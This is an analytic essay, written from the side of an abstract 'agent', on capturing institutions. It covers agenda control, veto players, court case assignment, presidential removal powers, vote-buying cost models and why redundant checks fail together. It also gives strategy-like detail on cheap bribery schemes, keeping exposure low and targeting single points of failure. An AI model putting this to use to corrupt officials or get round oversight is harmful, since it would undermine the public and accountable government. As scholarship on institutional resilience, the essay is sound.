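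In a parliament with one chamber and a disciplined governing party, it can take fewer people to pass a law than to block it, whereas in the United States blocking is much easier than passing. If the party has 110 of 200 seats and its members vote as their leader decides, an agent can pass a bill by persuading only the leader. To block a bill the leader supports, the agent would have to persuade 11 of the party's members to vote with the opposition, and each would be risking a career.

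However, influence over a single decision-maker gives less lasting control. Tsebelis points out that where one person decides, policy follows that person's wishes and changes when somebody else takes over. An agent that captures a party leader may lose everything at the next leadership contest. In the United States, the veto players who make a law hard to pass then protect it for years, because opponents who want to repeal it also need 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president.

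### How an agenda setter can lead a majority anywhere

So far the agent has needed more people the further policy had to move. Control of the agenda can break that link. Suppose three legislators, Ada, Ben and Cal, are choosing a site for a hospital, and rank the sites from best to worst:

- Ada: harbour, hilltop, station
- Ben: hilltop, station, harbour
- Cal: station, harbour, hilltop

Ada and Cal prefer the harbour to the hilltop, Ada and Ben prefer the hilltop to the station, and Ben and Cal prefer the station to the harbour. Each site beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts two sites to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third site always wins. A chair who wants the harbour starts with the hilltop against the station. The hilltop wins, and then loses to the harbour.

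In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1979) proved that circles like this one usually include every possible policy when policies differ in more than one respect, such as a defence budget and a social security budget. A chain of majority votes can therefore lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The theorem requires only that small changes in policy make small differences to how much people like it, and that no two people have identical preferences over any small range of policies. According to McKelvey, such a chain can even end at a policy that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

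For example, Ada, Ben and Cal each want as much of a 90 million budget as possible for roads in their own district. They start with an equal split. The chair wants the money to go to a consultancy and proposes the following changes one at a time.

| Proposal | Ada's district | Ben's district | Cal's district | Consultancy | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
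| First | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | Ada, Ben |
| Second | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 | Ben, Cal |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 45 | 40 | Ada, Cal |
| Fourth | 10 | 5 | 0 | 75 | Ada, Ben |

Each change benefits two of the three legislators, so it passes. After four votes the consultancy has 75 million and all three legislators are worse off than when they started, though the chair has bribed nobody and cast no vote.

A single point of influence, the power to choose what people vote on and in what order, can secure any outcome only under certain conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list them in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The chair must know everybody's preferences. The voters must vote sincerely and support a proposal even when they barely prefer it. The chair must also be free to make any number of proposals, however different from one another, and to put the status quo to the vote first.

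### What limits the agenda setter

The order of voting matters most. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last, so whatever survives the earlier votes must still beat it. The plan to give the consultancy 75 million would then lose unanimously to the equal split. The chair's best plan is to offer Ada and Ben 31 million each and Cal nothing, which leaves 28 million for the consultancy. The chair still has a good deal of power, but must now leave a majority better off than before.

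Voters can also look ahead. When the chair saves the harbour for last, Ben can see that a win for the hilltop, his favourite, will lead to the harbour, which he likes least. If he votes for the station in the first round instead, it beats the hilltop and then the harbour. A chair who expects this can still get the harbour by saving the hilltop for last. Cal then has to support the harbour in the first round, because a win for the station would lead to the hilltop, which he likes least.

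Strategic voting limits the chair more when many policies are available. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. The equal split covers the final budget in the table because it leaves everyone better off, and any budget that gives Ada less than 10 million and Ben less than 5 million would also lose to the equal split. Feld and colleagues cite a proof by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast that if voters know the whole agenda in advance and vote strategically, the outcome can't be a policy that the status quo covers. A chair can avoid this limit by revealing one proposal at a time, since voters who don't know what is coming have little choice but to vote sincerely.

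Feld and colleagues also show that majority voting pulls policy toward the centre, even when voters are sincere and the chair has full control of the agenda. They measure this pull with the yolk. On a map of two issues, a median line has no more than half the voters' ideal policies on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is r, a policy at distance d from its centre can lose only to policies within d + 2r of the centre. Each vote can therefore move policy at most 2r further out, though moving it inward is much easier. With a radius of one unit, a chair who starts at the centre needs at least ten votes to reach a policy 20 units away, and the proposals may have to make large swings across the map.

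Tsebelis reports that the yolk is usually very small and shrinks on average as the number of voters with distinct positions grows. McKelvey's result is therefore probably a better guide to a three-member board than to a chamber of 435. An agent whose target is near the centre of opinion can get a lot from the chair of either.

Committees break up the circle in another way. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one issue at a time. Suppose three legislators want to spend 10, 20 and 60 on defence, and 50, 10 and 30 on social security. If they vote on each budget separately, defence settles at 20 and social security at 30, the middle values, and no proposal to change just one budget can then win. This protects the result from the chamber's chair but gives each committee control of its own subject, so an agent that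 cares only about defence can ignore the other committees. Congress also often combines many subjects in one large bill, and voting on packages lets the circles return.

Veto players are a stronger protection, because each step in the chain then needs more than a bare majority. If Ada, Ben and Cal each had a veto, the chair couldn't divert even one million from the equal split, because any change would leave at least one of them worse off. An agenda setter is most powerful when a simple majority of one body can decide and the setter can keep making proposals.

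### Courts and the assignment of cases

The US Supreme Court has nine justices. It takes four to agree to hear a case and five to decide it. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled in two cases about whether the president can dismiss members of independent bodies. It decided Trump v. Slaughter, about the Federal Trade Commission, by six votes to three, so two justices would have had to switch sides to change the result. The vote in Trump v. Cook, about the Federal Reserve, was five to four, according to the radio programme Texas Standard, so one justice switching sides would have changed the result.

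Five justices can have a more lasting effect than a majority in Congress. If they misread a statute, Congress can pass a new one, but changing their interpretation of the Constitution requires either a later Court decision or an amendment, which takes two-thirds of each chamber and 38 states. An agent that wants to change the Court usually works through appointments, which require a vacancy, the president and a simple majority of the Senate. That can take many years, and because justices serve for life, they don't need continued support from whoever put them on the Court.

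An agent with friendly judges still needs a suitable plaintiff to bring the case, and the judges need legal reasons strong enough that other judges won't reverse their ruling.

In lower courts, the person who assigns the cases can matter more than any judge. Suppose an appeals court has 12 judges and draws three at random for each case. An agent with two friendly judges will have a majority on the panel in about one case out of 22. If the agent also controls the official who assigns the cases, it can have a majority every time. The full court may rehear the case, and a majority would then take seven judges. Random assignment protects against this, but courts don't always use it. Some US district courts send every case filed at a small courthouse to the one judge who sits there, so a plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing where to file.

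### Who controls an agency

Whoever can hire and dismiss an agency's leaders can influence almost everything the agency does. The FTC has five commissioners, and until recently the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who wanted to change what the agency did had to persuade three commissioners or wait for their terms to end. Trump v. Slaughter removed this protection and overruled Humphrey's Executor, the decision that had upheld it since 1935. An agent with influence over the president no longer needs to influence the commissioners separately.

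The ruling directly concerns only the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of commissions have similar protections, and those protections now look vulnerable wherever the commission issues binding rules, brings lawsuits or judges cases. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint.

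The Federal Reserve is an exception for now, but accounts of Trump v. Cook differ on how broad the ruling was. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling upheld the governors' protections against dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not given the governor Lisa Cook a chance to argue her case. On the narrower reading, a president who follows the right procedure might still be able to dismiss a governor.

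Dismissing commissioners is easier than replacing them, because new ones need the Senate's consent. Some commissions can't act without a quorum, a minimum number of members present. A president can stop such a commission from working by dismissing its members, but can't then get it to issue a new rule unless the Senate confirms replacements. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require quorums more widely, demand larger majorities within commissions or take back powers it has delegated. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto any law that reduced those powers. Congress would then need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto and reverse the effect of a decision made by six justices.

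Below the commissioners are the political appointees who run agencies from day to day. A US president can fill roughly 4,000 posts, most of them without the Senate's consent. According to *Quick exits*, an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, 2,928 appointees were serving on 31 July 2026 in the two main categories outside Senate control, non-career senior executives and the advisers and assistants known as Schedule C. That was the highest number in at least 40 years, nearly 400 above the previous record. That count excludes Senate-confirmed officials and some presidential appointees, and nobody has a reliable total for all political appointees. The GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the official list of senior posts lacked at least 130 positions that require Senate confirmation.

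One White House office selects the appointees in these two categories, with varying amounts of advice from the agencies. An agent with influence over that office could affect thousands of appointments without approaching any of the appointees. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, from the Partnership for Public Service, reports that most advanced democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred political posts. Career senior executives are the people best placed to notice an odd instruction and to know how to object. The same analysis found that their number fell from 8,127 to 5,837 in the year to January 2026.

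However, almost a quarter of the appointees who joined in the first 18 months of President Trump's second term have already left, and nearly half of those who left had served less than a year. An agent that influences an agency through an appointee may therefore lose that influence before the rule it cares about is ready.

Career officials have traditionally been harder to influence, because managers must give reasons for dismissing them and they can appeal. A new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career removes much of this protection from career posts that, in the government's view, influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 3 June that moved about 8,000 employees into the category.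 The administration had first estimated 50,000, and Bednar expects it to add more.

The order affects some offices far more than others. Bednar counted 137 affected positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees and oversees spending across the government, but only 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. Many of the affected employees are lawyers, budget officers and personnel managers, whose decisions affect everyone else's work. According to the Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*, affected employees can no longer appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. If they report wrongdoing, their own agency investigates the complaint instead of an outside office. An agency lawyer could once refuse to approve an illegal order with fairly little risk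 of dismissal, but the agency head can now dismiss that lawyer at will.

Courts may still reverse this. Unions and watchdog groups have sued, and Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, challenges both the rule and the order. The administration has also dismissed career staff by relying directly on the president's Article II powers. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported in late October that district judge Jesse Furman had found such dismissals contrary to civil service law and the separation of powers. That practice is separate from Schedule Policy/Career, and higher courts may disagree with his decision.

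Even full control over an agency's staff doesn't exempt a new rule from public comment and court review. If the agency gives the food producers their three years, the consumer group can sue, and a single district judge or two members of an appeals panel may strike the rule down. It is easier to keep an agency from enforcing a rule, because US courts seldom order an agency to bring a case it has decided not to bring. If the producers would be content with an unenforced rule, they may need to influence only the head of the agency.

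## What models of vote buying say about the cost

Voting rules fix the number of votes an agent needs, but not how many people it has to pay or how much. Economists and political scientists study those questions with models of vote buying, in which an outsider offers legislators something of value for their votes. The payment may be a bribe, a campaign donation or a new road in the member's district. The number of members it is cheapest to pay depends mainly on whether anyone else is bidding, and also on what the members care about.

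### A buyer with no rival

*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) considers lobbyists who can offer each legislator a different amount. Suppose 40 of 101 members already favour a bill, so it needs 11 more votes. The least reluctant opponent would switch for $1,000, the next for $2,000, and so on up to $61,000. A lobbyist with no rival pays only the first 11 opponents, for a total of $66,000. Snyder found that, in general, the largest payments go to members who are slightly opposed, because strong supporters need no payment and strong opponents cost too much.

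This plan depends on knowing who is wavering. A lobbyist who couldn't tell the members apart would have to offer all of them $11,000. The 40 supporters would take the money too, so the same 51 votes would cost $561,000.

Members also charge less for their votes on issues they care less about. Snyder found that lobbyists with extreme aims generally prefer an issue to be obscure, while those whose aims are close to the median legislator's prefer it to be prominent.

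In Snyder's model, members sell their votes at a price that doesn't depend on whether the vote changes the result. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes instead that members care only about the result and don't know how strongly their colleagues feel. In one example, a government offers investment in members' districts in return for votes to ban members from holding a second office. France passed such a ban in 2013, when more than 80% of its members of parliament held a second office.

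Suppose a bill needs two votes in a committee of three, and its passage would cost each member between $0 and $27,000, an amount only that member knows. If the buyer pays two members, each knows that the bill fails without their vote, so the buyer has to offer both $27,000 to be certain of passing it. If the buyer pays all three, slightly more than $8,000 each is enough, and the total falls from $54,000 to about $24,000. Each member accepts less because their vote may not decide the outcome, so they weigh the payment against only part of the loss. If each of the other two votes yes with a probability of two-thirds, they split four times in nine, leaving the third member to decide. A member who would lose $18,000 if the bill passed therefore expects a yes vote to cost $8,000.

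Louis-Sidois and Musolff proved that, unless the committee is too small, the cheapest plan pays at least about 50% more members than the number of votes needed, or at least about 76 members in a chamber of 101. An agent without a rival may therefore need to pay only a few wavering members if members object to voting for the bill, but most of the chamber if they object to its effects.

### A rival who bids second

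*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) adds a second buyer, who can try to win members back after the first buyer has made its offers. Suppose an agent wants to pass a bill in a chamber of 101 members who don't care either way, and a rival has $1 million to spend on blocking it. If the agent pays exactly 51 members, the rival has to win back only one, so the agent must pay each of them $1 million. If the agent pays 52, the rival has to win back two, so the agent can stop the rival by paying each member $500,000.

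More generally, if the agent pays 51 + k members, the rival has to win back k + 1 of them. The rival would target the members who received least, so the agent pays them all the same amount. If the rival's budget is W, each member must receive W/(k + 1), and the total is (51 + k)W/(k + 1).

| Members paid | Votes the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $51 million |
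| 52 | 2 | $500,000 | $26 million |
| 60 | 10 | $100,000 | $6 million |
| 75 | 25 | $40,000 | $3 million |
| 101 | 51 | $19,600 | $1.98 million |

Buying a bare majority costs 51W, while the whole chamber costs about 2W. Buying more votes is cheaper because each extra member forces the rival to spread its budget more thinly, which lets the agent cut every payment. All 101 members receive the same offer, so the plan needs only one independent signal. The agent still has to spend almost twice the rival's budget, so bidding second is a considerable advantage.

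When members have views of their own, buying everyone may cost more than buying a smaller majority. Suppose 50 of the 101 members dislike the bill and each want an extra $80,000 to support it. The cheapest plan is then to pay 75 members a total of $4.92 million, while paying all 101 would cost $5.98 million.

The political scientist Jeffrey Banks later found an error in one of the original propositions. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) but still expected bare majorities to be rare. Fehrler and Schneider tested the model in *Buying supermajorities in the lab* (2021) and found that lobbies bought supermajorities as predicted, but that the model predicted less well when both sides had to bid at the same time. Real lobbies rarely know who will bid last, so the general advantage of a safety margin is more believable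 than the model's exact prices.

### Paying only for deciding votes

An agent can sway a committee at almost no cost if it can reward deciding votes differently from other votes, as Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed. In his example, a developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price, and two votes are enough to approve the sale. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour $10,000 worse off. The developer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote decides the result. Each neighbour then faces three possibilities:

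- If both others vote no, the sale fails anyway, and a yes vote earns $1.
- If both others vote yes, the sale goes through anyway, and a yes vote earns $1.
- If the others split, a yes vote approves the sale and costs the neighbour $10,000, but the developer pays $10,001.

Each neighbour is always $1 better off voting yes, so all three do. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would still pass two to one if any one of them voted no. The developer pays $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. A single owner with the same preferences would have demanded at least $10,000. Talking it over doesn't help the neighbours, because each still gains by voting yes.

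The scheme works for committees of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. In a chamber of 101, the agent must make the offer to at least 52 members, one more than a bare majority, so that no single vote is decisive. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the agent must compensate everyone in full.

### What defeats the scheme

The developer has to know how each neighbour voted. Under a secret ballot it can reward only the result, and Dal Bó calculates that it must then fully compensate a majority. That means paying $20,000 in the case of the three neighbours, and making 51 full compensations in a chamber of 101. The cost is the same if the developer can see the votes but can offer only a flat payment for each yes.

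The neighbours also have to believe that the developer would pay the $10,000, which it hopes never to do. Suppose they trust it to pay only the $1. If one votes yes and two vote no, neither of the two wants to switch, because the sale would then be approved and the switcher would lose $10,000 in return for $1. The sale can therefore fail. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer keeps its promises, which he considers natural for a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying.

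Members cost more to buy if they care how they vote, whatever the result. If each neighbour would need $4,000 to make up for the guilt or lost reputation of voting yes, the developer has to pay all three that amount, or $12,000. If each would need $30,000, the cheapest plan is to pay two neighbours $40,000 each, which makes up for both the vote and the outcome.

Legislators have this kind of cost when constituents punish bad votes. A secret ballot can make it harder for a buyer to check how legislators voted, but it can also weaken the protection that constituents provide. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and put strong pressure on their representatives. Elections should therefore be secret, since ordinary voters answer to nobody, but legislatures may do better with public votes.

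Committees can also protect themselves through party discipline, if members agree in advance to penalise anyone who votes yes. They can also reserve the right to switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If all three neighbours have to agree to the switch, the developer can block the switch by fully compensating one of them, for $10,000. If any one neighbour can demand it, the developer has to pay $30,000, but each neighbour can then also veto good proposals.

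### How a second chamber changes the price

A second chamber makes passing a bill more expensive when a rival can bid last. Suppose the rival has $1 million and the bill must pass two chambers, each with 101 indifferent members. The rival can spend all its money in either chamber, so the agent has to protect both, and the price doubles from about $2 million to about $4 million. A president whose veto is final adds another $1 million, because the rival could spend everything on the president.

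Each chamber can also raise its own price by requiring more votes. If it requires 68 of its 101 members instead of 51, the rival has to win back only 34, and protecting that chamber costs about $3 million. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) uses a vote-buying model to show how a presidential veto or a second chamber can encourage a chamber to create internal hurdles.

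A chamber's incentive to raise its price depends on its share of the total price. If it is the only obstacle, doubling its price doubles the cost of passing the bill and may drive many buyers away. If the chamber charges $2 million and other bodies charge $3 million, doubling the chamber's price raises the total by only 40%, from $5 million to $7 million. The chamber then loses fewer buyers, and its members collect twice as much from those who remain.

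Only an agent that wants to pass a bill faces these added costs, and a second chamber sometimes helps even that agent. Testa points out in *Bicameralism* that pressure groups can get favourable laws when the two chambers don't have time to consider the consequences carefully.

### Promises, exposure and constituents

Courts don't enforce bribes, so each side has to trust the other. Paying in advance protects the member, but the member could then take the money and vote no. If members keep their word, Chen and Zápal (2019) found that paying in advance can let a leader pass policies that promises alone could not. The leader approaches members one at a time and pays the first ones in full because each of them is indispensable. Later members accept almost nothing because the leader could replace any of them.

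Exposure matters more when the payments are illegal. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting an offer, approaching 51 members carries about a 40% chance of exposure, and approaching all 101 carries about 64%. A secret buyer may therefore prefer a smaller majority even if a larger one would cost less. A government that openly promises bridges and hospitals has less reason to worry about exposure, so the case for supermajorities fits public spending better than secret bribery.

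Constituents can raise the price of a representative's vote, but a government may be able to win them over too. Dal Bó points out that the government can offer projects to whole districts on the same terms as the developer offered the neighbours. Voters then have less reason to punish a representative for supporting the government, so the representative's vote becomes cheap again.

Records of bribes, such as those from Peru, are rare, and legal donations are a poor substitute. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in the 1970s why American politics contained so little money when the policies at stake were worth so much. Dal Bó cites data in which interest groups received benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent, and suggests that one explanation is that capture is cheap. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that people donate mainly because they enjoy taking part in politics,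 not to buy policies. If they are right, the small sums don't show that votes are cheap.

### Influence through information and favours

Favours fit these models fairly well, because a party leader can give committee seats to members who vote as the leader wants and withhold them from the others. Members who expect a bill to pass anyway may also accept a smaller favour. In an example from Louis-Sidois and Musolff, a chief executive wins over board members with small favours because they all expect the board to approve the plan.

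Dal Bó's scheme doesn't work with information, because an agent can't take a study back from a legislator who votes no or make its contents depend on whether the vote was decisive. The price calculations don't apply either, since sending the same study to 101 members costs little more than sending it to 51. But information still has the most effect on members close to changing their minds, and an agent that expects a rival to publish a rebuttal still benefits from having more than 51 supporters.

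Members may also influence each other. *Influencing Connected Legislators* (Battaglini and Patacchini, 2016) models two interest groups that use money or information to compete for the votes of legislators who like to vote as their friends do. In a large chamber, a single vote is so unlikely to decide the outcome that friendships and the groups' offers matter more to how a member votes than the policy does. Each group then gives more to members with higher Bonacich centrality, which counts a member's ties and gives more weight to ties with well-connected people.

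Battaglini and Patacchini tested this on US Congresses from 2005 to 2015, using shared committees and shared universities as signs of friendship. Business donations followed Bonacich centrality, but the number of ties did not explain them. This is evidence about where donors sent their money, and weaker evidence that the donations changed votes.

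## What redundancy adds, and when duplicate checks fail together

Even after an agent has bought enough votes, someone without a vote may still stop it, such as a lawyer who won't approve a contract or an auditor who publishes the payments. Adding such people usually makes an institution harder to steer. How much harder depends on how the rules connect them and whether a single influence can reach them all.

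### Three ways to connect the same officials

Suppose a city has three officials overseeing its building contracts, and an agent has a 10% chance of swaying each one, independently of the others. The city could put them in series, so that a contract needs all three signatures. It could make them a board that decides by majority. Or it could make them parallel watchdogs, any one of whom can open an investigation. The table assumes that any official the agent fails to sway does the opposite of what the agent wants.

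| Arrangement | Officials needed to make the city act | Chance of success | Officials needed to keep it from acting | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in series | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |
| Majority board | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| Parallel watchdogs | 1 | 27.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Approvers work like veto players, so an agent needs to influence only one to hold up a rival's contract. It also needs only one watchdog to start a groundless investigation of the rival, but it must influence all three watchdogs to prevent an investigation of its own contract.

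The arrangement also determines which official matters most. Say the three would charge $10,000, $20,000 and $90,000. Buying a majority of the board costs $30,000, because the agent can ignore the most expensive member. If the agent needs all three officials to sign, or all three watchdogs to stay silent, the cost is $120,000, and bribery fails if the third refuses any price. In Peru, the government bribed most of the big television channels, but one it had not bribed broadcast the tape that helped bring the government down.

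Unlike a watchdog, an approver has to act for the agent to succeed. The agent can therefore keep a watchdog inactive by hiding the evidence instead of influencing it, but hiding evidence won't get an approver to sign.

### Wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act

In a passage that Acquisition Talk reprints, Landau, who admired the airliner's redundancy, also warned that managers who fix their solutions too early to economize get a false economy and control that is only "a ritual". The political scientist Jonathan Bendor worked out the benefit of duplication in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which the blog Farnam Street quotes. If each of a car's brake circuits fails one time in 10, and they fail independently, two circuits will both fail one time in 100, and three will all fail one time in 1,000.

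Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory of redundancy to cover two kinds of error, acting when an organisation shouldn't and failing to act when it should. He applied the theory to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one, and a check that makes one mistake less likely can make the other more likely.

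Lecture slides by Thomas (2015) on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident show the same trade-off with valves. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. With two valves in series, one can still stop the flow if the other sticks open, but either can block the flow by sticking shut. With two valves side by side, one stuck shut does little harm, but one stuck open causes a leak.

An agent can try to cause whichever error it wants, so requiring more signatures can help a company that profits from delay. If the city responds to a scandal by requiring five signatures instead of three, the chance of getting a crooked contract approved falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, but the chance of blocking an honest contract rises from 27% to 41%.

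### When one cause defeats every check

Engineers multiply probabilities partly because they can't test for very rare failures. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that US regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, far beyond what laboratory tests can show. The calculation lets engineers claim that reliability, but it is valid only if the parts fail independently.

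In June 1996, the guidance computer on the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it reached the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart.

This was a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail at once because they depend on the same thing. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause, which is the underlying fault, from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that fault. In Ariane 5, the root cause was the software error, and the coupling factor was that both computers ran the same software. In the city, the root cause might be a corrupt mayor, and the coupling factor might be the mayor's power to appoint all three officials.

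The usual way to calculate the chance that duplicate checks fail together is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, β is the share of each reviewer's failures that come from a shared source. If each of n reviewers fails with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. With three reviewers, a 10% chance that each fails and 20% of failures shared, this gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205, which is about twenty times the 0.001 that Bendor's calculation gives.

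| Reviewers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

The second reviewer still helps a good deal, but reviewers beyond the third make almost no difference because none of them can protect against the shared source.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe an engineering standard that puts β between 1% and 10% for sensors, and an older checklist that goes up to 30%. With three reviewers, even a β of 1% doubles the chance that all fail, and a β of 30% multiplies it by thirty. Officials who work in the same building and report to the same people probably share more causes of failure than a pair of pressure sensors do, though nobody seems to have measured how many more.

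Tougher voting rules also help less when officials' failures share a cause. If the three officials are independent, requiring unanimity instead of a majority cuts the agent's chance of success from 2.8% to 0.1%. If a fifth of failures are shared, it cuts the chance only from 3.8% to 2.1%. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the shared cause always defeats all three officials. A corrupt mayor might win over two appointees but fail with the third, and unanimity would then help more than the model predicts.

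The model also understates the danger because it treats failures as accidents. Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that security systems have to withstand intelligent people, who may think of an attack that the designers didn't. An agent that knows the mayor controls all three officials will try to sway the mayor instead of approaching them one by one. If it has a 10% chance of succeeding, it has a 10% chance of getting all three signatures, the same as if the city employed a single official.

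### What officials have in common

Separate watchdogs often depend on the same person for their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of separate federal agencies, in a single night. Alexander and Holloway (2026) modelled at-will dismissal of civil servants and found that protecting officials from dismissal without cause does more for public welfare when more of them belong to the other party. Officials from the other party are also the least likely to share the administration's blind spots.

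Shared funding has a similar effect. A finance ministry that funds the audit office, the anti-corruption agency and the competition regulator can weaken all three in one spending round without dismissing anyone.

Staff can also connect bodies that are formally separate. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner on which several engines failed during one flight, after the same maintenance crew had left the same oil seals out of all three. He also argues that designers from similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs, even when they work apart. If an industry's regulators, auditors and expert witnesses all trained at the same few firms and hope to return to them, an agent may influence all three groups through what those firms teach and whom they hire.

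If twelve newspapers print the same news agency report, the story has been checked only once. Legislators and judges who read different newspapers still depend on the same reporter. Officials can also make the same mistakes because they use the same database or, increasingly, the same AI model.

The standard defence against duplicate checks failing together is to make them different. According to Downer, experiments suggest that dissimilar backups are safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would be. The most reliable backups also use different inputs, as when navy navigators check a satellite position against landmarks on the shore. In the city, one watchdog might follow bank payments, another inspect the buildings and a third take complaints from losing bidders, so that forged invoices would deceive only the first.

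Diverse checks don't help if they all report to the same place. Aircraft need a mechanism that detects an engine failure and decides how to respond, and if engineers duplicated that mechanism, something else would have to choose between the two copies. Downer quotes a report to US regulators that calls some of these mechanisms "single points of failure". Similarly, if three watchdogs can only refer cases to the same public prosecutor, an agent can ignore the watchdogs and influence the prosecutor.

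A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. In 1995, US regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because it used a reserve part so rarely that the part could stay broken for a long time. Similarly, a watchdog that has reported nothing for five years may be honest or captured, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence. Bunn describes how nuclear plants address this problem by staging mock attacks on their own guards. A city could put a deliberately faulty contract through its review and see who objects.

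### Agencies that leave the work to each other

Unlike a car's duplicate brake circuits, officials may slacken when others have the same task. The political scientist Michael Ting modeled this possibility in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). In his model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to give the same task, and each agency then chooses its policy or how hard to work. Duplication can help a principal whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency already wants roughly what the principal wants. Several agencies can also achieve less than one, because each relies on the others.

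In a simple game, adding agencies makes it more likely that nobody investigates. Suppose stopping a crooked contract is worth $10,000 to each of two agencies, whichever one stops it, and an investigation costs $4,000. An agency on its own would always investigate, but with two, each would prefer the other to pay. If they can't coordinate, each settles on investigating 60% of the time. At that rate, an agency that doesn't investigate loses $10,000 in 40% of cases, an average of $4,000, which is the same as the cost of investigating. In 16% of cases, neither agency investigates. This rises to 25% with three agencies and 36% with ten, so an agent could get away with more than a third of its crooked contracts without influencing anyone. The agencies can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will investigate which contracts.

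Scott Sagan similarly argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites may leave the work to each other, that they may fail for a common reason, and that managers who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three arguments, including the one about common failures.

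Bunn showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the rate at which guards slacken. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder versions in which each addition takes away 15% or 5% of whatever effectiveness remains. The combined effectiveness is then:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
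|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the gentler curves more plausible because experienced managers around the world protect sites with large numbers of guards. But he had no public data to show which curve is right, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks. The safest conclusion for auditors and inspectors is that a second or third is usually worth having, but a sixth may not be.

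### When another check helps the agent

Each additional official is another person the agent can try to influence. If each official who sees a confidential draft has a 2% chance of leaking it to the agent, three readers give a 6% chance of a leak and ten give 18%. Extra people help the agent when any one of them can do what it wants alone, but hinder it when it needs all of them. Bunn's answer is a rule that nobody handles a critical task alone. A larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, but it also has enough people to follow such a rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards, for example, work in threes.

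Some officials who can stop the agent also have powers it could use, so adding more of them can increase the risk. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The risk of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines add more risk of an explosion than they remove from the risk of losing every engine. A captured anti-corruption office that starts prosecuting honest officials is like an exploding engine. The more easily an agent could turn a watchdog's powers against others, the fewer such watchdogs an institution should have.

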